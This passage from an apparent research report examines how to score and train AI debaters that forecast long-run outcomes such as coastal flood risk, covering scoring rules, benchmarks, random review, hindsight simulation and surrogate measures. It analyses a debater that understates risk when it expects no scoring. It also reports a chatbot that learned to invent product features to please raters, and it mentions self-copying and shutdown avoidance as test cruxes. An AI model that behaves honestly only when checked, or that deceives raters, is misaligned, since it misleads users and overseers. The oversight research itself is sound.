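Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which gives a loss of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected loss is lowest where its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero, which happens only at q = p. Bob would expect to lose 0.708 by reporting 0.20 and 0.647 by reporting honestly. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily than the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a flood a 1 per cent chance and then sees one loses 4.6, and this loss grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, while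 a Brier loss never exceeds 1. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as the usual ones for forecasts of events.

The proof applies to a forecaster's beliefs whether or not they are accurate, so someone who understands the coast poorly still does best by reporting what she thinks. The prospect of a single score is enough to make her honest, but we need a record of scored forecasts to find out whether she knows anything about the coast.

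### How many outcomes it takes

In a hypothetical set of questions, the true chance is always 0.35. One forecaster always reports 0.35 and another always reports 0.20. When the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier loss is larger by 0.2175. When it doesn't, her loss is smaller by 0.0825. On average her loss is larger by 0.0225 per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.143, more than six times as large.

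Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.143/√n. The gap equals two standard errors when √n is about 12.7, so it takes about 160 resolved questions to separate the two forecasters. For any true chance *p* and rival report *q*, the number is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

With 160 questions, the better forecaster will have the better average about 98 times in 100. Separating a forecast of 0.35 from one of 0.30 takes about 1,460 questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each event gives only one draw from the probability being tested. Telling a good forecast of 70 per cent from a poor one of 60 per cent therefore takes many questions, 336 by the formula.

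Their remedy was to produce questions in bulk. In the autumn of 2025, AI agents with web access wrote 1,499 questions that would resolve by the end of the year, and in January 2026 other agents looked up the answers and got about 95 per cent right. A trainer content with forecasts a few months ahead can therefore have as many outcomes as she likes, but those outcomes may not be fully independent. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one breakthrough or breakdown there could have decided many of them.

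A thirty-year claim gives only one outcome. If the city restores the wetlands, there is a 0.65 chance that no flood comes, and in that case the false report of 0.20 scores better than the true 0.35. Adding other cities would help only if their floods were independent, and cities on one coast share storms. Asking a separate question for each year does not help much either, because telling a yearly flood chance of 1.4 per cent from one of 0.7 per cent takes about 4,500 observations, or 150 independent cities watched for thirty years. Watching 4,500 independent cities for one year would give as many observations, if that many existed, but they would measure the chance of a flood this year, not in the 2050s.

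### Contests that pay only the top places

The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants to maximize her expected score. Many contests give prizes to the top few places, so she wants to rank near the top instead. Predicting the most likely outcome leaves her in the middle of the field even if it happens, because everyone else predicted it too, but she can win by betting on a surprise that comes true.

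Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured this incentive by simulation. In a tournament of five questions, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of each outcome competed against thirty others. When she reported what she knew, she finished in the top three 13.46 per cent of the time. This rose to 16.2 per cent when she distorted one forecast and 17.3 per cent when she distorted two. The incentive to distort any one forecast shrank considerably once a tournament had about ten questions.

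Small changes to a proper rule can also make it improper. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used to average each forecaster's Brier score over the days that a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question that has a 10 per cent chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. The forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only two fifty-seconds of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74 per cent for two weeks and 0 after that. The flood question has the same asymmetry, because a flood would settle it at once, while a "no" takes the full thirty years. The rule becomes proper again if the site divides the sum of the daily scores by the question's planned length, even when the question ends early.

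Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes through a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, or rewarding a group for its joint accuracy. Some contests divide the money. In the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the human entrants shared 5,000 dollars in proportion to their points, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in Hindustan Times.

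### Paying debaters for forecasts that resolve

A debate is a contest with two entrants and one prize, so careless scoring would cause the same problem in a worse form. Suppose the trainer rewards whichever debater has the lower Brier score for forecasting a flood behind the wetlands, and Alice and Bob both believe the probability is 0.35. If Bob reports 0.35, Alice can report 0.34 and win whenever no flood comes, which she thinks is 65 per cent likely. Bob's best reply is then 0.33, and they keep undercutting each other until both report 0. The judge learns only that both think a flood is less likely than not.

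Making rewards proportional to the difference in losses avoids this. Alice receives Bob's loss minus her own, and Bob receives the reverse, so the game is still zero-sum, as debate requires. Alice's report doesn't affect Bob's loss, so she again does best by reporting her belief. If Bob reports 0.20, she gains 0.0225 on average.

But what Alice says in the argument can affect Bob's loss. Sempere and Lawsen note that scoring forecasters against one another discourages them from sharing what they know, and can even reward them for spreading false information. One of the ten best forecasters on Metaculus reported commenting less over time for this reason. Silence would defeat the purpose of a debate, so the trainer could make both debaters commit to their numbers before they argue. Neither would then gain from misleading the other, and the argument would serve only to inform the judge.

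She should also choose the scored questions herself. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants to improve an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. Debaters who could influence the choice of questions would have the same reason to avoid the hard ones.

The trainer could also score the judge. After hearing both sides, the judge states a probability, and the trainer rewards the judge by the Brier score when the question resolves. The debaters are still rewarded for persuading the judge. Over thousands of resolved debates, a judge that is a model could learn which kinds of argument tend to go with accurate forecasts. The debaters would then have to persuade a judge with a forecasting record, which the earlier protocols do not require.

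Neither scheme scores the mayor's question. The debaters would argue about a few thousand questions that resolve within months, such as whether next winter's highest tide will pass a certain mark on the harbour wall, and the trainer would then trust them, or the judge, to be right about 2056. That trust is reasonable only if AI systems forecast well on questions that do resolve, and if both their skill and their honesty carry over from forecasts months ahead to forecasts decades ahead.

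### Training on events that the model has not heard of

Even a few months is a long time to wait for a reward in machine learning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, avoid the wait by having a language model forecast events from the months after its training text ends. The trainer already knows how these events turned out, but the model doesn't.

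The OpenForesight dataset consists of 52,183 questions generated from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, 745,000 in total, and another removed the bad ones and chose the best of the rest. A typical question asks for a name, such as who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Yes-or-no questions give a noisy reward, because a model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time.

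The model answers with a name and a probability *q* that the name is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a probability of zero always scores zero. Chandak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward.

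When Chandak and colleagues used this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster whose best guess has a chance *p* of being right expects a score of p². For a guess with a 10 per cent chance, that is 0.01, barely above the zero for answering "Unknown", so the model had little reason to look for a good guess on a hard question. They then added 1 point for a right answer, which raises the expected score for the same guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so reporting an honest probability still gives the best expected score. "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers, and accuracy rose. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's probabilities were so poor that it would have scored better by always answering "Unknown".

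They tested the small model on 302 questions about May to August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about fifteen times its size, though several larger models named the right answer more often. Newer systems have since outperformed all of these models, but the method needs only a model and a supply of recent news.

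The recipe also limits how far ahead the forecasts can reach. The trainer can only ask about events between the model's knowledge cutoff and today, a period of a year or two at most. To train a model on thirty-year forecasts this way, she would need one that had read nothing written after 1996. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes something close to this, an AI stripped of all knowledge of modern events, as the dream experiment for testing long-term forecasts.

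### When the answer leaks into the test

A language model asked today who would win the 2022 football World Cup will name Argentina with near certainty, because its training data covers the final. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a test of foresight can end up measuring memory instead. A model can also find the answer while searching for evidence, in an article written or updated after the event. Xu and colleagues call the first problem parametric leakage, because the answer is stored in the model's parameters, and the second feature leakage.

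Leaks spoil training as well as testing. More than 40 per cent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained their own answer. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without cleaning them, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. They rewrote or discarded the leaking questions, and let the model see only articles from a fixed archive that were dated at least a month before the question resolved.

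Ye and colleagues built a stricter test from 216 resolved questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as a probability. They gave each model a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, and blocked everything written after a chosen date, usually the day before the market closed. All nine models were older than the questions.

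The archive lowered the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, so without the archive this model did barely better than chance. The archive improved forecasts of events that people on Reddit had discussed in advance, but worsened them where people had only speculated. The overall gains may be slightly inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose markets for which the archive held strong evidence, and they searched for that evidence already knowing the outcomes.

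*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and let AI agents revise their forecasts on 330 questions as the news arrived. The questions had no list of answers to choose from. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ended with the right answer on 25 per cent of them, and several others scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. On 27 per cent of the questions it got wrong, GPT-5.5 had put a probability of at least 0.5 on a wrong answer.

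### How AI forecasters compare with people

If a test asks about events that have not happened yet, its answers cannot leak. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be told apart from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16 per cent. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not show that there is none. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, from Lightning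 Rod Labs, noted that the superforecasters were still first on the overall leaderboard that month.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when the institute last asked superforecasters for predictions. It has since adjusted statistically for differences between questions, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in the past. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is fair. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), also from Good Judgment, notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one of them did in April, as one would expect when close competitors are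 ranked on small samples.

ForecastBench scores also need careful interpretation because forecasters see the current market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined results for 527 forecasters as of 11 August. On these market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it by more than chance could explain across so many comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* separately tested methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions and found one that clearly beat a baseline of crowd estimates and historical averages, while well-known systems did not. A good score on a market question can therefore owe much to the traders, and the mayor's question has no market price.

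Metaculus compares AI systems with paid professional forecasters on the same questions in the same season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest figures. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Professionals still took the first four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

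An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies said such wins were more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. Together, the results put the best AI systems about level with the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A system can enter ForecastBench's main table 50 days after its first forecasts, but a thirty-year forecast takes about 220 times as long to resolve.

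### From months to decades

Whether skill carries over that far depends partly on how much the world changes. A forecaster who can find the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for current news will do well on next month's questions. Over thirty years the base rate itself may change, as it does for floods on a coast where the sea is rising. There is some evidence from human forecasters over shorter spans. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The better forecasters kept their lead as the horizon grew, but everyone's forecasts got worse. The few human records that span decades contain too little data to show whether skill lasts that long.

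Forecasting skill does not always carry over from one subject to another. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 without access to the news. GPT-5 was right on 84 per cent of questions about geopolitics and 52 per cent of those about sport. With 25 questions per subject these figures are imprecise, but so wide a gap is unlikely to be luck. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar failure among today's strongest forecasters, human and AI, who have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some experts reply that advances in AI tend to happen together, so these misses should count as one. A trainer would face the same difficulty with her record on coastal floods.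 According to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did much worse when asked for the chance of one event given another, which is closer to what a mayor choosing between two plans wants to know.

More skill doesn't make a debater honest. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on the questions that the trainer scores, but on the others, the debater is still rewarded for persuading the judge.

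Suppose Bob gains *g* for each unit by which he understates the chance of a flood behind the wetlands, because a lower number helps him win the debate. Suppose also that the trainer will score his forecast with probability *s*. If he reports *q* when he believes *p*, then compared with honesty he expects to gain

g(p − q) − s(p − q)²,

which is largest when he understates by g/(2s). Let *g* be 0.03. If the trainer scores every forecast, he shaves off 0.015 and reports 0.335. If she scores one in ten, he shaves off 0.15 and reports 0.20. If she scores fewer than about one in twenty-five, he reports 0.

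Scoring a random tenth of the forecasts could still keep Bob fairly honest if the trainer raised the stakes tenfold, but only as long as he couldn't tell which tenth. A capable model could easily tell, because a question that mentions 2056 cannot resolve during training and a question about the plan the city rejects cannot resolve at all. For both kinds of question, *s* is zero, so raising the stakes has no effect. Removing the date would not hide much, since a question about the sea level behind an unbuilt wall is plainly about the distant future.

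Training can't remove this behaviour, because a model that is honest about everything and a model that is honest only about questions due to resolve soon will give the same answers on every scored question and earn the same rewards. People sometimes behave like the second model without any training. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1 per cent on one platform who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company. A correct yes would earn a lot of points soon, while a correct no would take about five years to earn any, and by then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

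A model may do better. Being honest everywhere may be a simpler habit to learn than being honest only on scored questions, which requires the model to predict which questions will be scored. The trainer can also make such predictions less useful by scoring questions of many kinds and lengths. Some results from OpenForesight point this way. After training on news questions, the model's probabilities also became better calibrated (closer to how often it was right) on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, and its forecasts about events up to 2028 contradicted one another less. But in that experiment the model had no opponent to beat and no judge to persuade, so *g* was zero and it had nothing to gain from reporting a number it didn't believe.

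## Waiting for the outcome, and early signs used in its place

A debater has little reason to be honest in a forecast about 2056 if nobody will ever score it, so the trainer could promise to score it in 2056. In this approach, called deferred resolution, the trainer records a forecast now and scores it, or its author, when the outcome is known. For the flood defences, this takes five steps.

1. The trainer logs the debaters' forecasts, along with the exact question and the rule for deciding the outcome.
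2. The mayor chooses a plan and the city builds it.
3. Everyone waits.
4. When the outcome is in, the trainer scores the forecasts, for instance with the Brier score.
5. She applies the score as a reward to the debater that made the forecast.

Only the first step is easy, because by the second the city has already acted on untested advice. If Bob wins by understating the risk behind the wetlands, and the flood comes in year twelve, he gets his bad score only after the city has lost its billion dollars. Training normally lets a model make mistakes and then corrects them, which is tolerable only when the mistakes do little damage.

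Waiting also produces outcomes in a misleading order, because a flood settles a forecast immediately, while a "no" takes the full thirty years. Suppose 1,000 towns restore their wetlands and each has a 1.4 per cent chance of a disastrous flood every year. After five years about 68 towns have flooded, and the other 932 forecasts are still open. If the trainer scored only the settled forecasts, all of them would be floods, and a debater who had given every town a probability of 0.99 would have the best record.

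Even after thirty years she would have less evidence than the number of towns suggests. One storm can flood a whole coast, and a mistake about sea-level rise spoils the forecast for every town at once. If the outcomes of any two towns have a correlation of 0.3, then *n* towns are worth only

n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

independent ones. A hundred towns are worth about 3.3, and so are a million. It takes about 160 independent outcomes to tell a forecast of 0.35 from one of 0.20, so no number of towns on that coast would be enough.

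The last step fails because developers replace their models every year or two, so by 2056 the debater will have been out of use for decades. The trainer could keep a copy and adjust it then, but she would only be improving an obsolete forecaster. She also cannot count on the promise of a reward to influence the model in the meantime, as it might influence a person, because training changes a model through rewards it has already received. The city could instead hold the developer to the forecast, since the company may still exist in 2056. The company would then want honest debaters, but it would have no outcome to train them on until that year.

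### Reviewing a random sample

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposes a way to oversee a system without reviewing every decision it makes. Usually, people collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it, but the examples may not resemble the cases the system meets in use. Christiano would instead draw the examples at random from those cases and keep training the system while it works. People would review this small sample thoroughly, and in every other case the system would act on its prediction of what they would have decided. If it cannot tell which cases people will review, it has the same reason to be careful in all of them.

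Because the reviewers see few cases, they can spend a long time on each. Christiano suggests in *Human in the counterfactual loop* that even a weak predictor of such slow judgments might do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. He proposes testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot came closer to their conclusion.

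Checking a random sample of debates would help when claims can be checked but the checks are slow and expensive. Testing a model wall against storm waves takes months, and the laboratory charges a fee, so the trainer can't order a test for every debate. She could order one for every hundredth debate and raise the penalty for lying to make up for the rarer checks, as with forecasts scored at random.

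Sampling reduces the work of checking, but reviewers still have to wait for the outcome. If they study a flood forecast in 2027, they can report only what well-informed people believe in 2027, not what eventually happens. Sampling is also a poor defence against rare disasters. Suppose a system gives disastrous advice once in 1,000 decisions and reviewers examine one decision in 100. Over 10,000 decisions it will give such advice about ten times, and the chance that reviewers examine even one of those ten is less than 10 per cent.

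### Showing the rater a simulated future

If nobody can wait for the consequences of advice, a trainer can show the judge simulated ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* for chatbots that advise customers. Developers often train chatbots by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings depend on how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, first shows the raters a simulated outcome of following the advice.

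In the main experiment, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the full details of the three products. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the rater and the outside world. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's benefit as −1 if the product lacked the feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. When the rater judged the conversation immediately, its satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the rater learned whether the product met the customer's need before judging, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

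Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Before participants knew whether they had got what they wanted, they rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once they knew, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, which reflects how many buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second.

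The method works because the simulator does not see the conversation, so a chatbot that raises the rater's hopes by exaggerating cannot improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

But someone still has to vouch for the simulation's accuracy. In the shop this was easy, because the simulator only had to reveal an entry from an existing list of each product's real features. No such list exists for the coast in 2056, so a simulator would have to forecast the flood, which would replace the judge's opinion with that of whoever built the simulator. Suppose it floods the city in 20 per cent of its futures behind the wall and 15 per cent behind the wetlands, when the true figure for the wetlands is 35 per cent. Bob would gain nothing by lying to the judge, but training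 would still teach both debaters to recommend the wetlands. The debaters could dispute the simulator's rules in front of the judge, but then she would again have to answer questions such as how much the rising sea has changed the odds.

The simulator also has to stay independent of the debaters. In some of Liang and colleagues' tests, the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input may be enough in those tests, but if a developer rewarded and updated the same model that ran the simulation, training could change the simulated futures as well as the advice. The tests covered purchases, restaurant choices and course choices, and they say that long processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulation.

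### Early measures in place of late ones

Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival takes too long. Statisticians call such an early measure a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction of the long-run outcome. The method needs an experiment that shows how a treatment affects the early measures, and older records that show how those measures relate to the final outcome.

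Their example is a policy of smaller school classes, where the long-run outcome is whether pupils finish high school and the early measures are scores in mathematics and reading. In the simplest version, with straight-line relationships, the estimated long-run effect is

γ<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>2</sub>,

where the Δs are the policy's effects on the two scores and the γs, taken from the older records, measure how much each score adds to the chance of finishing. The sum equals the true average effect under three assumptions.

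- **Unconfoundedness.** In the experiment, nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. A lottery guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures. Among people with the same early measures and the same background, knowing who got the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measures and background have the same prospects in the older records as in the experiment.

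Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail for flood defences. Suppose a national programme assigns walls to half of 200 coastal towns and wetlands to the other half by lottery. For five years, engineers measure how high the water stands in the first street during ordinary storms. In older records, each extra 10 centimetres of water is associated with a 5-percentage-point higher risk of a disastrous flood within thirty years. The water stands 10 centimetres lower on average behind the wetlands, because plants slow small waves. The risk estimated from the index is therefore 5 points lower behind the wetlands than behind the walls, but in this example the true risk is 15 points higher, at 35% behind the wetlands and 20% behind the walls.

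The index doesn't account for wetland erosion. If a belt starts 400 metres wide and loses 5 metres a year, it is still 375 metres wide after five years, enough to stop an ordinary storm. After thirty years it is only 250 metres wide, and a great storm gets through. So two towns with equally dry streets in year five can face very different risks, depending on what stands in front of them.

Athey and colleagues recommend using many early measures, because together they capture more of the routes by which an intervention affects the outcome. The engineers could add the width of the wetland belt in year five, but they cannot learn from older records of towns without wetlands how that width relates to later floods. If the records date from before the sea began to rise, comparability fails too.

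Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions have no testable implications when the data come in two separate sets. The experiment includes the treatments but not the thirty-year outcomes, and the older records include the outcomes but not the treatments, so no pattern in either can reveal that surrogacy is false. In a debate, Bob cites the drier streets, which the judge can check. Alice correctly replies that dry streets in year five are weak evidence about 2056, but she has no data to prove it. The debate has narrowed to a claim the judge can check, and that claim favors the wrong plan.

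Surrogacy can fail even when a plan affects the outcome only through the early measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this happens when hidden causes affect both the early measures and the outcome. For instance, a rich town may have good drains that keep the street dry in year five, and may also spend more on repairing its defences for thirty years. Older records will then make dry streets look more protective than they are, and the index will overestimate the benefit of any plan that keeps streets dry. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the index for cases with hidden causes.

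### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed the participants for nine years. In Riverside, a lottery had put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. The programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over the nine years. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from the first eighteen months, using records from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment.

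The index gave 6.1 points, close to the true effect. The effect during those eighteen months was 11.7 points, but the gains later faded, so treating them as permanent would have nearly doubled the estimate. With only the first three months of data, the index gave 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell that eighteen months was enough only because they had the full nine years of data. Without the surrogacy assumption, the eighteen months of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test, but this did little harm to the estimate.

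They hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that later job programmes can rely on an index that earlier programmes have confirmed. A similar library for flood defences would need thirty years of flood records from a large enough number of wetlands restored in the 1990s.

Internet companies have more data than anyone else on how early effects relate to later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most said that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the effect estimated from an index of early signs, using the first month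 of data, was indistinguishable from the effect estimated from actual revenue eighteen months later.

The exceptions matter for the flood debate, however. Facebook showed a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks but more after three months. In both cases the effect of quality took time to appear, and the early measure captured only the immediate reaction. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. These companies run thousands of experiments a year, and for them the long term usually means months. The mayor would have to wait thirty years for a result, and she has only one coast to test.

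An index that was accurate for the plans people used to propose can also become inaccurate if debaters are rewarded by it, because they would then choose plans to suit it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a researcher uses clicks to predict purchases. This works when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait produces clicks without purchases. Similarly, debaters rewarded for dry streets in year five would learn to recommend pumps in the first street, which do nothing against a great storm.

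### Questions that settle early

A forecaster can also use early events to revise a long-run forecast without treating them as a substitute for the outcome. A crux is a question that will resolve early and whose answer would change the long-run forecast. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a flood behind the wetlands at 0.35 and Bob puts it at 0.20. They agree that this chance depends heavily on whether the belt loses more than 30 metres by 2031.

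| | Chance that the belt loses over 30 m | Flood forecast if it does | Flood forecast if it doesn't | Forecast today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Each debater's forecast today is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so neither expects the answer to raise or lower their own forecast on average. But Alice expects Bob's forecast to rise to 0.23 on average, and Bob expects Alice's to fall to about 0.31. The 15-point gap between their forecasts will narrow to 14 points if the belt shrinks that much and to 10 if it doesn't. The judge can measure the belt in 2031, and if the debaters committed to these numbers in advance, neither can claim afterwards that the answer was irrelevant. The trainer can score their forecasts of the erosion then, but she can't score the forecasts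 that depend on it, such as Alice's 0.42, until 2056.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes in a much larger disagreement, over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, all experts in the field. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

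The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts for 2100 the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Finding such abilities would move the sceptics, who put little weight on theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while not finding them after years of progress would reassure the concerned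 group. Yet the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points that separated the median pair. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

The two groups had different best cruxes. The concerned group's tended to be about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The institute also suggests that large disagreements may have no good crux because, if a single question could settle most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

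Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the forecasts covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the concerned group's was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The rest of the disagreement came from assumptions that no event before 2030 would test. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

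The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute selected because they disagreed strongly. They estimated for themselves how they would react to events that hadn't happened. Better questions may exist, and the institute invited readers to suggest them. Even so, the result is discouraging for debates about the distant future. The participants were careful, argued for weeks and understood each other's reasons well, but they found few questions that could be checked within seven years and would bring their views closer together. A trainer who needs answers within months would find even fewer.

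### Whether a model can name its own cruxes

AI debaters might find cruxes that people missed, but they would have to know what their own forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models know this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had models forecast the same event many times and compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. They defined a crux as a question that divides the model's own forecasts and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They then asked a model to predict the cruxes in advance.

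The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than they would have after a random reshuffling. Before one college basketball game, for example, the model suggested that free throws might decide the result, but one question the forecasts actually disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of them. Nine forecasts of a game gave 28 distinct cruxes, with no sign that more forecasts would stop adding new ones.

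Reber and colleagues used 59 basketball games and 15 questions from Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasters searched the web, so it may have lacked evidence that they found. On the basketball games, it had all the reports that the forecasters used, so missing evidence can't explain its results there. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may predict their own behavior better. Reber and colleagues were also looking for disagreements about any fact, past or future, rather than for events that will settle a long-run forecast. CruxBench, a separate test that they describe, comes closer to measuring whether a model can find such events. It scores a model's chosen question by how far the answer moves the price on a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin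 toss), compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of the answer at random.

A trainer therefore shouldn't rely on a debater's account of what would change its forecast. She would do better to run the same debate many times, see which facts the forecasts depend on, and ask the debaters to commit to numbers for those facts.

### What long track records could show

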